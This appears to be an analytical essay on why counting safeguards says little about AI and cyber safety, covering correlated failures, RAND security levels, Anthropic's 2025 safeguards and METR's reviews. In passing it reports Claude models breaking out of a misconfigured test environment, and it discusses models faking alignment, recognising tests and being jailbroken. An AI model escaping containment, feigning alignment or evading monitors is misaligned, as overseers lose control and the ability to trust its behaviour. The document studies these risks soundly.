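*SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of studies of cyber risk, shows that simple statistical comparisons can produce spurious results in which more security seems to lead to more harm. Company size is one likely cause, because big companies have more to steal and more ways in, and can also afford more controls.

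For example, suppose that having many controls cuts the chance of a breach by a third, from 30% to 20% for large firms and from 6% to 4% for small ones. Suppose also that 80 of 100 large firms have many controls, but only 20 of 100 small firms do.

| | Firms with many controls | Expected breaches | Firms with few controls | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| Small | 20 | 0.8 | 80 | 4.8 |
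| All | 100 | 16.8 | 100 | 10.8 |

We'd expect 24 breaches if all 200 firms had many controls and 36 if none did. But 16.8% of the firms with many controls had breaches, compared with 10.8% of the others, so someone who ignored firm size might conclude that controls are harmful. Size is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the number of controls and the chance of a breach.

The usual remedy is to compare firms of similar size. That works only for confounders the researcher can measure, and a firm's attractiveness to criminals is harder to measure than its number of staff. Woods and Böhme propose treating both attractiveness and the firm's true level of security as hidden quantities. The number of controls is then only one imperfect indicator of security.

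Controls can also help firms notice breaches. Suppose one firm suffers 10 break-ins and notices 8, while another suffers 16 and notices 4. The first firm is safer but reports twice as many. This may explain why companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to have reported breaches, a result Sokol and Wang describe. Or the companies may have set up the committees because they were already attractive targets.

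Breaches can also lead organisations to add controls. Many organisations in the 2022 survey bought new controls after an incident, so a study that counted controls at the end of the year and breaches during it would find a positive correlation between them.

All of these problems make controls look less effective than they are. Researchers who allowed for what makes some companies attractive targets, and who looked for differences in controls that weren't a response to risk, have found robust evidence that more controls make a breach less likely. That evidence is the best reason not to read the hospital study, or any simple comparison, as proof that adding controls is pointless.

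Field studies can also overstate the effect of controls. A company with many controls may also have competent managers who train their staff and fix problems quickly. If those habits prevent the breaches, the controls will look more effective than they are. An average effect also doesn't show which controls reduced breaches. A firm that learns that companies with 20 controls have fewer breaches than those with 10 still doesn't know which 10 to add.

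### A short list with a purpose

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme covers just five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user accounts, and protection against malicious software. The government chose them to stop common internet attacks that need little skill. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a set of questions and an assessor reviews the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

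The scheme therefore has a short list of controls that address a clear threat. The British government has reported that organisations with these controls make far fewer insurance claims than others. This is encouraging, and insurance claims are an outcome that matters, unlike the number of certificates issued. But organisations chose whether to adopt the controls, and careful ones are more likely to do so, so the controls probably explain only part of the difference.

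Insurers are well placed to find out which controls work. They ask applicants about particular controls, such as whether staff need a second device to log in, and later see who makes a claim. They also lose money if they get this wrong, whereas an auditor usually gets paid either way. But an insurer may refuse companies that lack a control it considers essential, and so never see their claims, and applicants may exaggerate the controls they have.

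Until recently, few outsiders could make such comparisons. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues note that companies considered data on their security, incidents and losses too sensitive to share. They suggest using cryptography that calculates totals for a group of companies without revealing any one company's figures. With enough companies, this could replace arguments about the number of controls with estimates for each control.

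### Applying these findings to AI

The finding about auditors' incentives is the easiest to apply. Under the White House accord, each of the six companies is to hire its own external auditor, as companies already do for ISO/IEC 42001. The pressure to please clients could be greater than it was for TRUSTe, because an auditor that specialises in advanced AI may have only a handful of possible clients. TRUSTe had more than a thousand customers and could do without any one of them. However, the public watches these companies much more closely than it watched the average website with a privacy seal, and an auditor that missed a disaster would be widely known for it.

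Company size is also likely to be a severe confounder. The leading AI developers have the most safeguards, the most capable models and the most users. They may also look harder for incidents and disclose more of them. Anthropic and OpenAI, the top scorers in the audits of companies' promises, have both disclosed break-ins by their own models. We would learn very little about whose safeguards work better by comparing their incident counts with those of a small developer that publishes nothing.

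The statistical methods in these studies would be harder to apply to AI developers because they rely on large samples. Edelman had data on half a million websites, and the hospital study had data on 938 breaches. Suppose there were twelve leading AI developers, and a safeguard cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 6% to 4%. If six developers had the safeguard for ten years and six didn't, we'd expect 2.4 incidents in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small, or reverse it, and the models would have changed completely over those ten years.

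This is less of a problem for the thousands of businesses that use AI systems. For instance, researchers could compare how often patient records leaked at similar hospitals with and without an approval rule for outgoing messages.

Disclosure rules may also help. Sokol and Wang cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches reduced the resulting identity theft by 6.1%. This modest effect came from making companies report what went wrong rather than which controls they had. California's and New York's incident-reporting rules for AI developers take the same approach, which works less well if nobody notices the harm.

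Rahaman and colleagues' method doesn't require many companies or a real disaster. A regulator could give each auditor an AI system with known weaknesses, such as a filter that fails in one language or a monitoring tool that someone has switched off, and count how many the auditor finds and how many it insists be fixed. The auditors shouldn't know which system is the test. The regulator would also have to publish the results with the auditors' names. The researchers couldn't do this because the scanning companies' terms prevented it.

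## Does adding layers add protection? Experiments and reliability theory

An auditor who finds that a company's filter fails in one language may hear that the failure hardly matters because other safeguards will catch what the filter misses. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for guarding against the same danger with several protections, so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. The psychologist James Reason compared the protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up all the way through.

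*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth in its plans for preventing misuse and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle. The "multi-layered approach" that OpenAI advertised to the Defense Department also relies on it. The case for defence in depth is strong, since no known technique makes an AI system safe enough by itself. But how often the layers fail together depends on what causes each one to fail.

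### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose a company has three layers, each layer misses 10% of attacks, and an attack has to get past all three. If the layers fail independently, one layer missing an attack doesn't change the chance that the next will miss it too. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of attacks, or one in 1,000. Ten such layers would all miss one in ten billion.

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures have a common cause. For example, all three layers might use models trained mostly on English, so an attack in a rare language gets past them all. The common cause defeats every layer in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of attacks. Each layer also misses another 8% independently, and all three miss the same attack this way in 0.08³, or about 0.05%, of cases. The total is about 2.05% of attacks, roughly 20 times as many as before.

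| Layers | Attacks that succeed if failures are independent | Attacks that succeed if a fifth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0003% |

A fourth layer of the same kind barely helps, because it doesn't stop the 2% of attacks that get past every layer for a common reason. The company would do better to halve the share of failures with a common cause, which would lower the three-layer rate to about 1.07%. It could also add a much weaker layer that fails for unrelated reasons. Even if that layer missed 30% of attacks, only about 0.6% would get past all four. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers choose safety methods this way, often preferring a less reliable method to one that fails when the others do. On a questionnaire, the company would tick the same box for either kind of fourth layer.

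In the invented hospital example, the two filters shared a blind spot that the approval rule didn't have. This calculation doesn't apply to the four "layers" in the White House accord, because only one of them acts on the models.

The calculation also assumes that attacks arrive at random. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that safety engineers face natural hazards and human error, while security designers face intelligent people who may think of something the designers didn't. An attacker who discovers the common cause can use it every time, so the 2% in the table could become much higher.

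### Why engineers multiply anyway

By multiplying failure probabilities, engineers can claim a level of reliability that nobody could measure. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that US aviation regulators expect a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is far longer than anyone can run a test. But if two independent parts each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, engineers can calculate, without testing the pair, that both will fail together only once in 100 million such periods.

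Downer collects cases in which the parts turned out not to be independent. In 1982, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash near Indonesia and lost all four engines, which restarted once the plane had glided out of the ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large for it to handle. The identical backup computer shut down a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, several engines failed because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on each one without the seals.

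A company that builds three filters on the same underlying model risks having one flaw disable all of them, as happened with Ariane 5's primary and backup guidance units. If one team configures all three filters, it may make the same mistake in each, as mechanics did with the L-1011's engines.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

One possible remedy is to make the backups different. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same job, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of such programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling. Voting differs from a set of filters, any one of which can block a request, but the promised reliability of both depends on the assumption that failures are independent.

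John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification that originally came from an aerospace company. The program had to read simulated radar data, decide whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. Working separately, the students wrote 27 programs. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared their output with that of a program they had good reason to trust.

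The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, we'd expect about 126 such tests. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when we'd expect less than one in the whole million. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so they weren't due to one university's teaching.

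Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students what had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones, because the people who write the tests share the programmers' misconceptions. If so, a company could improve every layer through testing while a growing share of the remaining failures had a common cause.

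Voting still helped a great deal. These are the average failure rates:

| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program | About 700 |
| Three programs voting, as observed | About 40 |
| Three programs voting, if failures had been independent | About 1 |

The observed rates come from Knight and Leveson, and the last figure follows from the programs' individual failure rates. Three programs were about 17 times as reliable as one, which is a worthwhile improvement but a small fraction of what independent failures would have given.

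### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had championed N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had used a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the programs were too small. They also said that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these criticisms around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

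Most of these objections look weak. The programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had reported failure rates, whereas a casual process should have produced bad programs. The students had tested their programs themselves before the acceptance tests, which served only to keep unusable programs out of the study. UCLA's latest experiment had used larger programs, but it counted faults without checking whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

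Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the programs went wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has failed. Joseph's objection has some merit when stopping is safe. In the Swedish signalling system, a disagreement between the two programs turned the lights red. A chatbot can also refuse when its safeguards disagree, though this annoys some legitimate users. An aircraft's flight controls have to keep working even when their programs disagree.

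The best answer to the critics was a larger NASA-led experiment, which tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 simulated inputs. Failures again weren't independent, but three programs voting together failed about a thirtieth as often as one. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, including Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, published the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991).

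Both experiments used small programs written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson said that their result might not hold for other problems. They advised against relying on N-version programming in critical systems if the reliability analysis assumed that versions fail independently, but they didn't conclude that it was useless. Butler and Finelli of NASA added, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high, because it would take too long to see enough failures.

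The question is relevant again because AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. If one model writes all the versions, their mistakes may be even more alike than the students' were.

### How an extra layer can make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra layer can increase the danger as well as waste money. He was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

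#### The extra part brings its own danger

Sagan uses jet engines as an example in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A spare engine can keep a plane flying when another fails, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Downer uses deliberately pessimistic numbers, assuming that a plane can fly on one engine, that each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and that one failure in ten is an explosion that brings the plane down.

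| Engines | Chance of losing the plane |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |

The second engine makes the plane much safer, but the third and fourth make it less safe. Boeing used real failure rates in a similar analysis and decided that two engines would be safest for its 777. An added guard could work for the terrorists, just as an added engine could explode. An AI company that records every conversation to monitor for misuse likewise creates something new for thieves to steal.

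#### People leave the work to each other

Unlike machines, people may take less care when they know they have backups. Sagan called this social shirking. The design writer Don Norman gives a possible example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had helped review the craft. Norman suspected that having so many reviewers made each one less thorough. He had no direct evidence of this, and a smaller group might also have missed the error.

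#### People take more risk because they feel protected

In January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might slow the first seal. Managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but they changed their minds after an official reminded them about the second seal, which the cold also affected.

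Sagan read this as overcompensation, in which people use up added safety by taking more risk. The official inquiry instead stressed the pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's procedures had gradually made risky decisions seem normal. Whichever explanation is right, the managers relied on a backup that failed from the same cause as the part it backed up. Overcompensation also appeared in Gan's economic model of an AI race, where companies used some of their added safety to go faster.

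#### How strong are these effects?

Sagan showed that extra protection can backfire, but not how often it does. Bunn focused on this weakness in his reply. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, which makes six guards useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, combined effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards in Sagan's version and at about 92% with five in Bunn's. In Bunn's version, it also never suddenly drops to zero. Nobody had data to show which version was closer to the truth.

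Bunn also thought that guards could become more effective in larger groups, because guards who expect to be outgunned may run away. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, and one traitor matters much less among 20 guards than among five.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated the three effects and found that they weren't equally dangerous. Infiltration alone made security fall as the number of guards grew. Shirking alone only wasted money, but it made infiltration worse when the two were combined. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security, but it left the system with so many risky facilities that infiltration could easily make security fall. Security recovered when managers got better at supervising guards as they hired more of them. The simulation depends on assumed numbers, like Sagan's and Bunn's examples, but its remedy makes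 sense for AI companies too. A company that adds safeguards faster than it adds people to maintain them may lose track of which ones work.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI companies can add a layer cheaply by having one model check another's work. How much this helps depends on whether the checker tends to miss the same errors the first model makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if both were accurate overall. It therefore makes sense to choose a checker from a different developer, but the most accurate checkers may also share the most errors with the model they check.

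Two studies from 2026 suggest that the overlap can be large. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move perfectly together. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then by a standard formula, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent people. Some of the models' correlation would arise among any sensible forecasters, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, so the comparison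 is fair only if the people and the models faced similar questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The study attributes the gap to shared errors, but a vote can also do worse than the best voter because weaker models outnumber it.

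All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 60. Even if each model had been right only half the time, all 15 would have missed the same question about once in 33,000 if their errors were independent. Some of the questions all 15 missed may have had a faulty answer key, but that could hardly explain the whole difference unless nearly all of them did.

These studies cover exams and forecasts, which are different tasks from safety monitoring. A model might fail to write a secure program and still notice that someone else's program is insecure. A company that uses one model to check another could test the checker by counting how many of the first model's harmful answers it lets through, since the checker's overall accuracy may not hold for those answers.

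### Alignment methods that fail together

Dung and Mai asked a similar question about alignment methods. They reasoned through whether each of seven conditions might defeat each of seven methods.

Three of the methods are relatively cheap and fit the way companies already train models. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third has a weaker model supervise a stronger one. By Dung and Mai's analysis, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

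- The model's abilities grow too far or too suddenly for its supervisors to judge its work.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Later training on some narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes the model harmful in general.
- Judging an answer turns out to be no easier than producing one.
- The model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

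A company using all three could truthfully list three alignment methods, although any of these conditions might defeat them all.

Dung and Mai thought two other methods, debate and representation engineering, would complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and it doesn't depend on anyone judging the model's answers. Both could still fail if the model learned the wrong thing from its training, a weakness that Dung and Mai found in six of the seven methods. Nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

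Their analysis is theoretical and, by their own description, exploratory. It lists conditions that could defeat each method but gives no probabilities, so it can't provide the "fifth" in the earlier calculation. Two methods might both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different occasions. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which may well fail for different reasons than training does. That is a reason to combine training with monitoring, provided the monitor isn't a copy of the model it watches.

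### What a company would have to publish

Layers help most when they work in different ways. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so a fault in one instrument often won't affect the others. Downer reports that in experiments, backups with different designs were safer than identical ones, though less safe than they would have been if their failures were independent. Different designs can still be based on the same assumptions about normal conditions. If engineers design several engines to withstand small birds, for example, a swan will threaten all of them.

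A layer count is useful only if the company first states which threat each layer addresses and which layers the same attack would have to get past. Nuclear regulators specify the threat by defining the number and abilities of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. As Bunn says, a force that easily stops three attackers may be hopeless against ten, so calling it "effective" makes little sense without saying against whom.

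The company would also need to test the layers separately and report how much their failures overlap. Suppose two filters each miss 100 of the same 1,000 test attacks. If they fail independently, both will miss about 10. If a fifth of their failures share a cause, both will miss about 26, and if they have exactly the same weaknesses, both will miss 100. A buyer who knows only that each filter catches 90% can't tell these cases apart. The company could publish the number of attacks both filters miss without revealing how either one works. It should also disclose what the layers have in common, such as an underlying model, a supplier or a team that can switch them all off.

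A test of the whole system matters more than any of these figures, because its result reflects shared causes of failure that nobody thought to list. Nuclear sites hold mock attacks for this reason. The guards are probably more alert than usual because they know it's a test, but the exercises have still exposed weaknesses. An AI company can run far more tests than a nuclear site. If 3,000 varied attacks all fail, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks of that kind would succeed. This holds however many layers the system has and whatever causes of failure they share.

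The words "of that kind" matter because real attackers may try something the testers didn't. If a single successful attack could cause a disaster, even one success in 1,000 attempts may be far too many. To demonstrate a rate of one in a million in the same way, the company would need about three million attacks without a success. For much rarer failures, it would run into the limit that Butler and Finelli described.

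## Accounts of safeguards chosen by threat analysis

The American research organisation RAND started by considering the likely attacker in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 report on preventing theft, as nuclear regulators do. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it added safeguards against people who might use its models to make weapons. An employee has since described how this affected the company's daily work, and outside reviewers have read some of its private reasoning, so there is some evidence of the approach's burdens as well as its results.

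### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers graded attackers by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation. They listed about 38 ways to get at a model's weights, such as exploiting software flaws or bribing staff, and judged which grades of attacker could use each one. They then defined five security levels, each by the grade of attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough resources for one operation |
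|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading hacking organisations, mostly states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of them | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

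A company that claims level 3 is predicting what will happen if ten experienced hackers spend months trying to get in. It could list encryption, staff vetting and access limits without predicting anything.

A company can truthfully report that it limits access to its model weights while doing little to stop insiders from selling them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each employee who can copy the weights has a one in 1,000 chance each year of taking a bribe to do so. The chance that at least one of them sells the weights is then 0.5% a year if five employees have access, and 39% if 500 do.

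A claim about an attacker is also easier to test. A company could hire ten good hackers for a few months, and if they reached the weights, it would know that it wasn't at level 3. If they failed, it would have only moderate evidence that it was, since another team might find a route they had missed. A company can't test level 5 this way, because it can't hire 1,000 people with a state's resources.

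The levels still depend on expert judgment. RAND also suggested measures for reaching each one, so a hurried company could treat the report as another checklist and adopt the measures for level 3 without asking whether criminals could still get in.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic says the new filters were mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help making chemical or biological weapons. Such people can use stolen weights or try to trick the model into answering.

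Anthropic chose different safeguards for the two routes. It used classifiers, automated input and output filters, to stop people from tricking the model into producing content related to these weapons. It tightened security around the weights to prevent theft, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

The limit on outgoing data is well suited to protecting a large model's weights, because they fill an enormous file. If the file is two terabytes, a thief who can copy a gigabyte per second needs about half an hour. If the systems let out only a megabyte per second, the theft takes 23 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice. The limit works whether the thief got in through a software flaw or with a stolen password. It does much less to protect small files, such as a customer's records or a description of how Anthropic trains its models.

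Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed these safeguards met its standard. It argued that the people it was worried about would find it too hard to get sustained help with a weapon, because they would have to keep getting past the classifiers while Anthropic looked for such attempts and fixed the weaknesses they exposed. It didn't claim that nobody could ever get a dangerous answer. Critics can dispute any step of this argument, which gives them much more to challenge than a statement that a company has an output filter.

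The weakest step may be how hard the classifiers are to get past. A commenter on Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* estimated that anyone could jailbreak basically any model (get past its safeguards with specially written prompts) in roughly ten hours, a tiny fraction of the time a weapons project would take. The commenter admitted to having thought about the subject for only about five hours. Even if the estimate is right, the classifiers might still work against the less skilled people they were designed to stop, who may need much longer than ten hours or attract attention while they try.

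Amodei has offered some evidence that the threat is real. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. His statement doesn't establish how many other attempts the company missed.

### What the policy did to daily work

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, is not a neutral source. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company with her brother Dario and others, so his family has a large financial stake in its success. He also led the rewrite of the safety policy, and his complaints about the old version help justify the new one. His praise for the old version is more persuasive because it doesn't serve that purpose.

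Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's written policy made its models harder to jailbreak. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. But much of the work came after the research. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decided who could be exempt. Anthropic also had to get partners that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same classifiers.

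The people involved had different managers and priorities, and some had their own views about what was dangerous. A public goal gave them a reason to cooperate, and one officer tracked decisions across the company that might affect that goal.

A rival can see that Anthropic has classifiers and build its own, but it can't see most of the work behind them. If the rival exempts every large customer that complains, its classifiers will offer much weaker protection than Anthropic's, even though the feature is the same.

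To write the safeguards report, staff also had to gather information from across the company, which Karnofsky thought gave them a much better idea of their biggest weaknesses. Later, when someone proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He was still "pretty uncertain" whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics had been worth so much effort, and moderate resistance on more topics might have been better.

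#### The neglected side of security

Karnofsky considered the limits on outgoing data a reasonable bet. But he worried that the focus on protecting weights had drawn effort away from the many small, "unsexy" security improvements that would help against a wide range of threats.

Staff also disagreed about which attackers they were trying to stop. Some thought the weights should be safe even from technically sophisticated employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower goal that did not require stopping sophisticated insiders, and he thought the company probably met it even without the limits on outgoing data. If he is right, those limits, Anthropic's most prominent security measure, were unnecessary for the lower goal and insufficient for the higher one.

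The break-ins by Claude models fit Karnofsky's worry about ordinary security. In the three that Anthropic reported in July 2026, the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed "a failure of operational security" as well as the models' own behaviour. Checking a test environment's settings is the kind of unglamorous work Karnofsky meant. However, the environment belonged to another company, and the mistake may have had nothing to do with the effort spent on protecting weights.

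#### Goals that nobody could reach

The unreachable goals in Anthropic's old policy also came from threat analysis. Karnofsky explains that they were based on what would make the danger low, with little regard for feasibility. Staff who were supposed to prepare for state-backed attackers could either attempt projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon, and their work lacked the urgency that had helped produce the classifiers.

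He concluded that a goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a faster time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record. But the company decides what is achievable, and setting a modest goal does not make a state-backed thief any less capable. Anthropic partly deals with this by promising that its Risk Reports will address any gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry.

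### What reviewers with private access found

The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Its argument rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning roughly that Anthropic hasn't overlooked an important way for things to go wrong. The section also lists ways the argument might fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

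Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A list of the company's safeguards could have looked the same before and after those incidents.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

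A customer who counted Anthropic's safeguards and concluded that the risk was low would therefore have been right for the wrong reason. Limited capability also protects only temporarily, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last. As that protection weakens, more will depend on whether the safeguards work.

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, even though Anthropic could have truthfully answered yes to a questionnaire that asked whether it monitors its models. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on the internal report, so they didn't test the monitoring themselves.

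METR had also found problems in earlier reports. In March, METR (2026) warned that Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6 might be less reliable if the model could tell it was being tested. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that this model and less capable ones were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also thought the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

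The reviewers' access has varied. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), they read an unredacted draft and interviewed staff. METR had much more access for a study, run from August to October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models, and could question researchers about what the numbers meant.

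With its extra access, METR found that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public. Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

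Readers still have to trust the reviewers. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it redacted nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

Reviewers may also have reasons to be lenient. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees share social circles with people in AI safety, and could become major donors to the sort of nonprofit that might review the company. METR is a nonprofit that developed the idea of these safety policies with Karnofsky, but its published reviews have been quite critical.

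### Copying when nobody is sure of the threat

A small developer might decide from all this that threat analysis isn't worth attempting. If the experts are partly guessing, a small company may do better to copy the best guess available. Anthropic has far more staff and money, and its reviewers still found its evidence inadequate. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. The worst attacks have also been rare or have never happened, so companies can't learn from past losses as insurers do.

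A small company will often do better by copying a large rival's safeguard than by relying on its own threat analysis. Suppose its own analysis would lead it to the right safeguard half the time, while the rival chooses correctly 80% of the time. If both face the same threat, copying is the better choice. But if there is only a 60% chance that they do, and the rival's safeguard is useless against any other threat, copying works 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6), slightly less often than the company's own analysis. With these numbers, copying is better only if the chance that they face the same threat is above 62.5%.

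So the small company needs to judge whether it is in the same position as its rival, but it may not need to estimate how likely an attack is, which is usually harder.

Threat analysis leads to different conclusions about copying Anthropic's two main safeguards of May 2025. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a small company's chatbot as easily as a famous one, so the classifiers are worth copying if the small company's model is equally capable. The limit on outgoing data is worth much less to a company that builds its product on a model anyone can download, because a thief has no reason to steal weights that are free. That company would do better to spend the money protecting its customers' records.

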